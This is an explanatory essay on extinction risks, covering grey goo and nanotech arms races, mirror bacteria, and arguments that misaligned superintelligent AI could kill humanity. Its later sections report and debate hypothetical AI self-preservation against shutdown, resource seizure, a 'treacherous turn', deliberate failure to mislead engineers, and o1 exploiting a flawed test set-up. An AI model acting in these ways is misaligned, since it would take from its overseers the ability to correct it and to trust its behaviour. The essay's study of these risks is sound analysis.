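Suppose, again using invented probabilities, that a terrorist bomb has a 10 percent chance of going off in the next decade and would kill 200,000 people, while a large nuclear war has a 1 percent chance and would kill five billion. The bomb is ten times as likely, but its expected death toll is 20,000, while the war's is 50 million, or 2,500 times as high. In 2009 Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat. He may have been right that it was the most immediate, but it is much harder to argue that it was the most extreme when the United States and Russia had thousands of warheads ready to use.

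## Why was molecular manufacturing classed as an extinction threat, and does the case still stand?

Molecular manufacturing was classed as an extinction threat largely because its supporters expected it to produce machines that copy themselves, and factories that copy themselves and make weapons for almost nothing. A nuclear war can use only the weapons that countries have already built, and today's arsenals are far too small to reach everyone. Weapons that could copy themselves would not have that limit. Nobody is known to have built such machines or factories, and recent lists of extinction threats often leave nanotechnology out.

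### Building with single molecules

The American engineer Eric Drexler made molecular manufacturing famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He argued that all manufacturing rearranges atoms, but that present technology does so clumsily, handling them in "unruly herds", as he puts it in a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He proposed machines called assemblers, too small to see, that would position reactive molecules so that each one bonded where the design required. Huge numbers of assemblers under computer control could build large objects with nearly every atom in its planned place.

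Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, in their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, distinguish molecular manufacturing from most of what companies sell as nanotechnology. Ordinary nanotechnology uses large machines to make tiny, simple things, such as the particles in sunscreen that block ultraviolet light. Some of these particles may be poisonous, but Phoenix and Treder thought the risks were like those of other industrial chemicals and would not be existential. Molecular manufacturing would use tiny machines to make large, complicated things, including more of those tiny machines.

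By 2008 supporters of molecular manufacturing expected these machines to sit inside a "nanofactory", a box that might fit on a desk. Phoenix had calculated that a nanofactory weighing about a kilogram could build a copy of itself from simple chemicals in a few hours, using roughly 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of product. Someone with one nanofactory could soon have two, then four, and could use them to make almost anything for which a design existed.

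### From one machine to all living matter

The proposal depends on machines that can copy themselves. Drexler imagined a machine that places a million atoms a second. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so one such machine working alone would need 19 billion years to assemble them, which is longer than the universe has existed. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a machine that could copy itself, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. At a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions. The copies would also copy themselves, so after ten hours there would be 2³⁶ machines, or about 69 billion.

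Drexler worried that such machines might escape and feed on living things. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo scenario. Freitas and Merkle point out that the physicist Freeman Dyson had already discussed self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture.

The number of doublings needed to get from one machine of mass m to a total mass M is

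n = log₂(M ÷ m)

All life on Earth has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Reaching that total from one machine of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, or a trillionth of a gram, takes about 102 doublings. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that is about 28 hours.

The estimate barely changes if the inputs are wrong. Living matter is about 23 percent carbon, so machines made mainly of carbon might turn only that share of it into copies, but that would still take 100 doublings. A first machine a thousand times lighter would add ten doublings, or less than three hours. Most of the destruction would come in the last three hours, before which the machines would have consumed only about a thousandth of all living matter.

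### What would slow the machines down?

The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, but they have never consumed the Earth because they can digest only some kinds of matter and need the right temperature and acidity. A machine that could consume any matter might escape those limits but would still face others. Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate these other limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment.

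Machines that escaped from a single laboratory would need about a month to reach the whole world if they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second. An attacker could shorten this to three days by releasing them at 100 evenly spaced places, or to 40 minutes with a million places. Distance would therefore slow an accident much more than a well-prepared attack. Shortages of particular elements could also slow copying. The designs Freitas looked at contained so much sulphur that finding enough might make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better design could use less.

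Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 million joules, so the last doubling would release some 5 × 10²³ joules across the world. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore

t = E ÷ (R − S)

where E is the heat released, R is the power the Earth radiates, and S is the power it receives from sunlight. R rises steeply with temperature. If the Earth warms by 4°C, R exceeds S by about 10¹⁶ watts, and t is about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

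| Average warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months |
| 19°C | about 4 months |
| 92°C | about 12 days |
| 1,700°C | about 17 minutes |

The last row shows the pace of the 28-hour scenario. Since wood can catch fire at about 230°C, the machines would ignite the biomass long before they finished consuming it. Machines that released only a thousandth as much heat could in theory complete their last doubling in 17 minutes without boiling the oceans, but Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

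This rules out the fastest version of grey goo unless someone finds a far more efficient design. But it doesn't show that people would survive, because a swarm that heated the Earth's whole surface by 92°C would kill everyone even if it left most of the forests uneaten.

Freitas was more optimistic because he thought the machines' heat would make them detectable. Satellites could spot unusual warming, and 20 months would be enough time to organise a defence. Machines that multiplied slowly enough to avoid detection by their heat would need many years, and plants would grow back in that time. He estimated that such machines would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. People could also find them by regularly sampling soil, air and water.

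Freitas's own worst cases make this optimism look fragile. In one of them, machines float in the air, build themselves from its gases, and run on sunlight. Instruments could detect them once they had blocked 1 percent of the sunlight, but about three and a half hours later they would have blocked nearly all of it. Dust monitors might detect them earlier. Freitas proposed launching defensive robots from a million sites, about one for every town, to catch the machines with a net of microscopic fibres. People would have to build this defence before the attack. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about self-replicating machines, objected that such a shield would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

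Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage and reproduce. But he and Ralph Merkle later opposed giving up molecular nanotechnology altogether. They expected a ban to fail and thought it would mainly hold back the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences.

### Accident and attack

Phoenix and Drexler gave a simpler answer to grey goo in their paper *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). Drexler's original fear assumed that factories would use small, self-contained machines that could each build a complete copy of itself. He and Phoenix argued that manufacturing doesn't need such machines. They said that a nanofactory would be more efficient, and that its parts could no more replicate out of control than the parts of a car factory.

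To survive and spread outside a factory, a replicator would have to withstand the weather, move around, find materials, turn them into fuel and components, and carry full instructions for building itself. Phoenix and Treder concluded that molecular manufacturing appeared to pose no risk of creating free-living replicators by accident. Drexler himself dismissed the scenario as "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

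This is a strong argument against an accident, but it does not cover deliberate design. Phoenix and Treder knew of no reason why a free-living replicator would be impossible. They thought it would have no commercial value and little military value, but that reckless hobbyists, blackmailers or apocalyptic sects might still make one. If it were made of something like diamond, which no organism can digest, it could persist without being very efficient. Removing it might be difficult even with other nanomachines.

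Bostrom had already separated the two dangers in 2002, ranking deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden ways to cause extinction and accidental grey goo sixth. Engineers could prevent accidents by avoiding self-replication, by keeping replicators in sealed containers, or by making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. An attacker would have no reason to take such precautions. Bostrom also warned that misuse and accident could overlap, as they have with nuclear technology. Nuclear reactors cannot destroy the world, but governments used the same science to build missiles and put them on alert, which created a risk of accidental war.

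He thought attackers would have the advantage at first, because one destructive replicator seemed much easier to make than a defence covering the whole planet. The technology would also be hard to control because, unlike nuclear weapons, it would not need rare materials or large, recognisable plants. According to Reason, Phoenix told the Oxford conference that attack looked much easier than defence because there are more ways to destroy things than to defend them.

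Freitas argued almost the opposite, because breaking a complicated machine usually takes less material, energy and time than building one, and defenders could prepare their robots in advance. Both arguments can be right. Destroying a single replicator might take few resources, but having enough defenders everywhere on Earth before the first replicator appears would take far more. The attacker's advantage would then be greatest just after the technology arrived, when someone could build a replicator but nobody had yet built the defences. Bostrom expected such a period of vulnerability.

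### An arms race between factories

Phoenix and Treder worried more about weapons than about replicators. Their conference abstract, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, begins its list of dangers with a fast arms race that leads to global war. Much of the reasoning comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland.

Gubrud looked at what happens when weapons factories can copy themselves. If two countries have equally good factories but one starts later, the first country's advantage is

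2^(d ÷ τ)

where d is the delay and τ is the time a factory system takes to double. Gubrud suggested that τ might eventually be about 15 minutes. A country that started one hour late would then face an opponent with 16 times as many weapons. The gap would close once both sides ran short of materials, perhaps within a day, but a government that feared an attack during that day could not safely wait to see what its rival would do. Strategists call this arms race instability. Each side has a strong reason to build first, even if neither wants a war.

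He also expected crisis instability, where each side has a reason to shoot first. The oceans and nearby space would fill with small weapons from both sides, positioned close together. A country that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before the order to fire back arrived. Cheap sensors would also make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine, so a nuclear power could no longer count on its submarines to survive a first strike.

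Phoenix and Treder gave further reasons why Cold War deterrence might not work again. The Cold War involved two main rivals, whereas many countries might have nanofactories. Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect, but a small nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. Countries that could make everything at home would trade less, and so lose less by fighting. A victor might also rebuild so quickly that the destruction no longer seemed a good reason to avoid war.

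They disagreed with Gubrud, who thought several countries would probably acquire the technology at about the same time. They thought a lead of even a few months might be decisive, and that whoever had it would be tempted to disarm everyone else. This could end in a permanent world dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe only in the wide sense.

It is harder to see how such a war would kill everyone. Gubrud warned of a world war, and governments that fight to win have little more reason to attack remote islands with nanotechnology than with nuclear weapons. Phoenix and Treder admitted that nobody appeared to have published a detailed study of the weapons. They suspected that writing the weapons' software would take longer than designing the hardware.

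Gubrud did suggest one route to extinction that fits the earlier evidence about nuclear war. He thought molecular manufacturing could quickly increase nuclear arsenals to millions of warheads, and that countries might also build very large devices to spread radioactivity. A million warheads with today's average yield would total 200,000 megatons, more than three times the fission yield that Feld estimated would cover all land with lethal fallout. An arsenal that large would remove one of the main reasons to think people would survive a nuclear war.

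The other route to extinction is through weapons that choose their own targets and automated factories that build replacement weapons. Such weapons could search for survivors and might keep doing so after the people who launched them had died. But this scenario requires advanced AI as well as molecular manufacturing, so it is not clear that nanotechnology is the main source of the risk.

### Can anyone build it?

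The best-known argument about feasibility was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a co-winner of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers could never work. A chemical reaction depends on many atoms around the place where the bond forms, and there would be no room for all the tiny fingers an assembler would need to control them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the finger holding it and fail to come off.

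Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that hold every atom. Ribosomes, which are molecular machines in living cells, follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins without such fingers.

*Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two men in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that these work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. Smalley was not convinced and ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories about monsters.

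Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers, because every bacterium shows that microscopic machinery can build complicated molecules from instructions and copy itself. But bacteria do this with soft materials in water, so they are not evidence that dry, rigid machines could build diamond-like objects at high speed. Smalley was right that nobody had shown how to do that.

*A Matter of Size*, the US National Research Council's 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, did not find molecular manufacturing impossible. It said researchers could calculate some properties of such systems in theory, but could not reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding work that could connect the theory with laboratory demonstrations.

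Laboratories can now place some atoms precisely, but they are far from building a nanofactory. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, moving them one at a time. In 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described a processor built around nine phosphorus atoms placed precisely in silicon. Its makers used large laboratory machines to produce one small component, so it is still ordinary nanotechnology by Phoenix and Treder's distinction. Freitas thought the simplest free-living replicator would need about 70 million atoms.

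Progress has also been slower than supporters hoped. According to Reason, Phoenix and Treder expected this kind of nanotechnology within a couple of decades in 2008, and 18 years have now passed. The slow progress casts doubt on their timetable, but it is much weaker evidence that the machines are impossible.

### Why the threat dropped off the lists

In the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the likeliest cause of extinction. Few researchers would rank them so high today. The main reason is probably that no one has built a working machine. Another is that Drexler himself rejected grey goo, the most vivid scenario.

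The meaning of "nanotechnology" also changed, as governments and companies put their money into new materials and regulators looked at the dangers of those materials. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a broad consensus was forming on only one point, the need to study how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. Kosal's *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* found that the predicted new class of weapons that would change the balance of power "remains to be realized". In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell spoke to Phoenix while investigating molecular manufacturing as a possible global catastrophic risk. GiveWell's notes describe molecular manufacturing as a longer-term concern and say that existing nanotechnology is most likely not catastrophic.

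Meanwhile, AI and biotechnology advanced quickly. Someone with limited time or money to spend on extinction risks could study existing systems in those fields, but nanotechnology had no comparable systems to test.

These are good reasons to think that nanotechnology is unlikely to cause extinction soon. They affect the chance that anyone builds the machines, but the Oxford speakers were apparently judging what the machines could do if built, and that part of their case has changed less. A free-living replicator that could eat almost anything would still be an extinction threat, if one is possible. The case for nano-built weapons was weaker from the start, because it lacked an explanation of why a war would go on until everyone was dead.

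People who worry about superintelligence now often use nanotechnology as an example of what it might invent. If molecular manufacturing is possible and the obstacle is that human engineers don't know how to design it, a much more capable engineer might succeed. Phoenix and Treder expected the reverse, with nanotechnology producing much better computers and those computers producing AI. The argument for worrying about superintelligence does not depend on this example, which is only as plausible as Drexler's proposal.

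### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since identified mirror bacteria as a self-copying hazard that is closer to existing science. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

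In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Most had initially doubted that the danger was serious.

Their main concern is that mirror bacteria might not trigger many immune defences, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. If it failed to respond properly, mirror bacteria could multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants might be vulnerable for similar reasons.

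Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Phoenix and Treder saw a similar advantage in a replicator made of diamond. Mirror bacteria would probably find less usable food, so they might grow slowly or fail to establish themselves in many places. But they could be dangerous without doubling every 1,000 seconds. If they persisted in soil and water, they could keep infecting people, animals and crops for as long as any remained.

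| | Grey goo | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Closest existing thing | none that can copy itself from raw materials | ordinary bacteria |
| How it would kill | by consuming living matter, or by heat or darkness | by infection, and by the loss of crops and ecosystems |
| What might stop it | heat, scarce elements, defensive machines | lack of usable food, and any defences that still worked |
| Main uncertainty | whether anyone can build it | how well it would spread and infect |

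Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They didn't predict human extinction, and they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Nobody can safely test the whole scenario, because that would require making the organism. Researchers can still study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, and existing experiments suggest that mirror proteins often fail to trigger antibody production.

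Humanity's long survival alongside ordinary bacteria offers little comfort here, because people have never met a mirror bacterium.

People in remote places would also be less safe than in a nuclear war. Wind, water and migrating animals might carry the bacteria to islands that no missile would hit, and unlike the soot of a nuclear winter, the bacteria might never go away. Some people might survive in sealed shelters or with specially designed drugs, but they would eventually need to grow food, and Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could protect whole ecosystems. Extinction is a reasonable worry if mirror bacteria could spread as widely as the warning suggests, though nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

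The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 thought the ability to make it was at least a decade away. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts expect it could become possible within the next few decades, and that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. However, *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reported that the scientists who gave the 2024 warning did not believe anyone was then actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

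Much of the response has focused on preventing anyone from starting to make mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues recommended that funders refuse to support research aimed at creating them, but that work on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful medicines, should continue. They doubted that built-in safeguards would be enough, since evolution or human error could defeat them. The warning also led to a workshop at the US National Academies, described in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" making mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

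Kalra and colleagues explain that some people might still try to make mirror life because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the organism, or wrongly suppose that it would make a controllable weapon. The researchers recommend that the United States promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so, and that it work openly with China to prevent it. Gubrud expected almost the opposite for nanotechnology, an arms race in which each country would hurry to build self-copying factories because being second could mean defeat. A country that made mirror bacteria first would gain no comparable advantage, because it would have no reliable way to protect its own people, farms and forests.

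In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026), Nield reported that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection could help people respond sooner, which is what Freitas hoped his satellites would do for replicators. It would be less useful once mirror bacteria had spread, and Kalra and colleagues think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

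## Why is artificial intelligence classed as an extinction threat?

The argument for classing AI as an extinction threat concerns a system that, unlike a mirror bacterium, could seek people out and change its methods when they fought back. The argument has five steps.

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and probably will.
2. Such a system may have goals that its makers did not intend.
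3. Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and to stop anyone from shutting it down.
4. It would be able to overpower humanity.
5. Human survival would then depend on its goals, which might lead it to kill everyone.

Researchers call a system with unintended goals misaligned. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, just as people have wiped out many species unintentionally by clearing their habitat.

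The chances of the steps multiply, as they do for a terrorist bomb, so someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 33 percent for the whole argument. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) makes the similar sceptical point that a lot would have to go "consistently and infallibly wrong". But multiplying can also understate the danger, because if people build many such systems, a single bad one might be enough.

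### From I. J. Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published an early version of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the explosion might bring a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

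His later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), gave the idea its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Writers often leave out this condition, as Gizmodo did. In 1965 Good was hopeful and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998, according to the writer James Barrat, he suspected that the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

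Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book that giving a machine the right aim was the hard part. Good had written as if designers could simply supply it. Yudkowsky's example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and would value whatever they had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. He argued that the system would pass every test while it was weak, because it could then produce smiles only by helping people. Hibbard disputed the criticism and had already replaced the proposal with one that relied on people expressing agreement.

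Bostrom had given a similar example in 2002. A system told to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, then gave general reasons to expect such outcomes. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a system could be brilliant at planning even if its only goal were to count grains of sand.

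Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many of the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. A system will usually achieve its final goal better if it keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, and gains better technology and more resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could always use another computer. It could also have reason to eliminate people, because they might try to stop it and because their bodies and land are resources.

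Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together for a wide audience. Quillette credits it, more than any other book, with turning AI safety from a "silly" concern into a "serious" one. Its conclusion was fairly cautious. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarizes it as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion.

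Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their case also reflects how AI has changed since 2008. Instead of writing most of a system's behaviour by hand, engineers now adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, so they don't choose its goals directly and can't easily identify them afterwards.

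Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is also less confident. In his review, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Aaronson), he doubts that goals and abilities are independent "in the sense that will matter in practice". This objection is fair, because the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and can't show that the minds people actually build will have bad goals. Today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and might pick up human values from it. Yudkowsky and Soares's online notes, *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, list several hopes of this sort, such as that a system smart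 enough to understand suffering must come to care about it. That hope is weak, because a skilled torturer understands suffering too. Learning from people makes good goals more likely than in a mind picked at random, but it does not guarantee them.

### No final battle and nowhere to hide

At the Oxford conference, Yudkowsky named three features that set a hostile superintelligence apart from other catastrophic risks, according to Reason. It would kill everyone without a final battle. People would have nowhere to hide, because it could find them wherever they went. And they would get only one chance to make a friendly superintelligence, so they could not learn from a failed attempt.

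He expected no battle because he thought the two sides would be so unequal. An AI might think a million times faster than a person, in which case it could do a year's thinking in

31,536,000 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 31.5 seconds

In his chapter, he warned readers not to picture a hostile AI as a human genius, who would be a relatively mild threat. He preferred a comparison between species, in which a wolf can't understand how a gun works or what sort of effort goes into making one.

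Superintelligence also does badly on the five questions about what makes a hazard capable of killing everyone.

| | Nuclear war | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach everywhere? | soot does, but most other effects don't | anywhere its machines or weapons can go |
| How long does it last? | about a decade for the soot | as long as the system keeps running |
| Does it multiply by itself? | no | it could copy its software and build more machines |
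| Does it seek out survivors? | no | it could, if its goals gave it a reason |
| Does it stop people from rebuilding? | only as a side effect | it could do so on purpose |

Most reasons to expect that some people would survive a nuclear war depend on nobody trying to kill everyone. An opponent able to plan, such as a hostile AI, could attack remote islands, burn seed stores, and return later to kill any survivors.

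A superintelligence could do these things only if it had physical means, such as germs, robots or control of human weapons. Compared with nuclear war, which could be fought with existing warheads, the danger in the table would be much harder to survive but is also much less certain to be possible.

An AI would also need a reason to chase survivors. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) suggests that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. This is a strong reason to stop survivors from rebuilding a computer industry, but a weaker one to hunt down people who have no computers. Soares thinks, however, that killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever.

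Yudkowsky claims that there is no learning curve. People will have years of experience with weaker systems, but *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) explains how that experience might mislead them. Suppose that self-driving trucks and military drones cause some fatal accidents, and that smarter versions cause fewer. People would reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. They might be right until some system became capable enough to achieve its goals better without human cooperation. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn".

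It would not have to follow a long deception. In one of his examples, a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by answering questions well and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

Bostrom shows that good behaviour from a weak AI system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, but he does not show that people would learn nothing from weak systems. If abilities rise gradually, some misaligned systems will probably try something harmful before they can succeed, and researchers could study those failures. People would have only one chance with the first system that could overpower them, and how much they will have learned by then depends a good deal on how fast the systems improve.

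### Would an intelligence explosion happen?

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered was k, the average number of further splittings that each splitting of an atom caused. In an AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement made possible. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a limited total of

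1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each self-improvement an AI makes leads to k more on average, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,700 when k is 0.9994, and the total has no limit when k is 1.0006. Fermi's team added material to their reactor slowly and steadily, but its behaviour changed completely when k, in that case the average number of new fissions each fission caused, passed 1. Yudkowsky thought AI might make a similar leap after years of slow progress.

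Passing 1 doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. At k = 1.0006, the number of new improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which would be more than three years if each round took a day. The reactor's reactions were fast because each round took a tiny fraction of a second, and nobody knows how long a round of AI research would take once AI systems did all of it.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. By the 2010s, keeping computer chips improving at the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and the other 10 percent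 took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what programs can do, for example in chess.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that whenever an AI's ability doubles, it does research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes f times as much research as the last one. The time for the nth doubling is then

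tₙ = t₁ × (f ÷ 2)ⁿ⁻¹

If the first doubling takes a year and f is 1.5, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. In theory, the system would complete infinitely many doublings within four years, so a real system would speed up until it hit some physical limit. If f is 3, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes 38 years.

Thorstad's own figure for chips partly supports his opponents. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about 20 doublings of transistors per chip is only 16 percent more researchers per doubling, which makes f about 1.16, far below 2. His best reply is that doubling the transistors on a chip is not the same as doubling the ability to do research. If it takes many doublings of computing power to make a system twice as good at research, f could easily be above 2.

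Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that modest changes can have large effects. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. But much of that progress came from people accumulating knowledge over thousands of years, so it isn't clear how much a larger brain contributed on its own. Yudkowsky later called the returns from reinvesting intelligence "an open problem" in his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

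The extinction argument can be made without assuming an intelligence explosion. If people kept improving AI at an ordinary pace, they could still end up with systems far more capable than themselves. Slower progress would give them more time to notice and fix problems, and make it less likely that one system got far ahead of the others. So Thorstad's objections, if they are right, make the danger more manageable but do not remove it.

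### Would it try to survive?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems have no such history. In their view, people who fear an AI takeover are projecting their own animal nature onto machines.

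Bostrom had agreed with much of this in 2012. He wrote that designers might build a system that placed no value on its own survival, and he disliked the term "AI drives" because it suggests something like a human urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A system with any goal that extends into the future would usually have a similar reason to stay running. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is switched off.

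An AI system might be indifferent to which copy of it survived. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a system that expects its makers to give its successor similar goals. Such a system could accept being switched off, and might even deliberately fail in a way that gave the engineers false confidence in the next version.

LeCun made his best argument in a 2019 online debate with Russell, when he replied that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. A robot that must fetch one cup of coffee, stop when told, and never hurt anyone has little reason to take over the world.

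But such limits are hard to set precisely. Bostrom considers a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, and then check again. Each check would add almost no certainty, but if the system had no other goal and no penalty for using resources, it would never have a reason to stop.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, adds that companies have a commercial reason to build persistent AI. They want AI that can cure cancer, he argues, and a system that gives up easily won't do that. He expects that if one company settled for an easygoing system, a competitor would build a more persistent and more profitable one. This persistence doesn't require emotions. The chess program Stockfish has none, yet it fights for every pawn because it searches for winning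 moves. As an example of persistence, he cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got around a broken computer security exercise by exploiting a flaw in the test's own set-up.

LeCun is right that survival instincts do not come with intelligence. The danger comes from systems that persistently pursue long-term goals, which people have strong commercial reasons to build. Whether they will also build in reliable limits depends on engineering and on how careful companies are, and LeCun is much more optimistic about both than Yudkowsky.

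### Would it kill everyone?

A misaligned AI system that took over might not aim to harm people, and some people hope it would leave humanity alone.

Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI system would not spare life on Earth. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and it could surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. The Sun has vastly more energy than the living world, but a system trying to get as much energy as possible would take both.

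Yudkowsky calculated how little it would cost to let the Earth keep its sunlight. The planet's share of the Sun's output is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6,400 km ÷ 300,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than one part in two billion. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give a stranger even that much, because someone who doesn't care about the result has no reason to pay even a tiny amount for it.

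He doesn't expect trade to save people either. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the theory assumes that both countries go on existing. After cars arrived, a horse could still do useful work, but often not enough to pay for its hay. A superintelligence might get more from the sunlight and land that people use than from anything they could offer in return. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online notes to the 2025 book, states more generally that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

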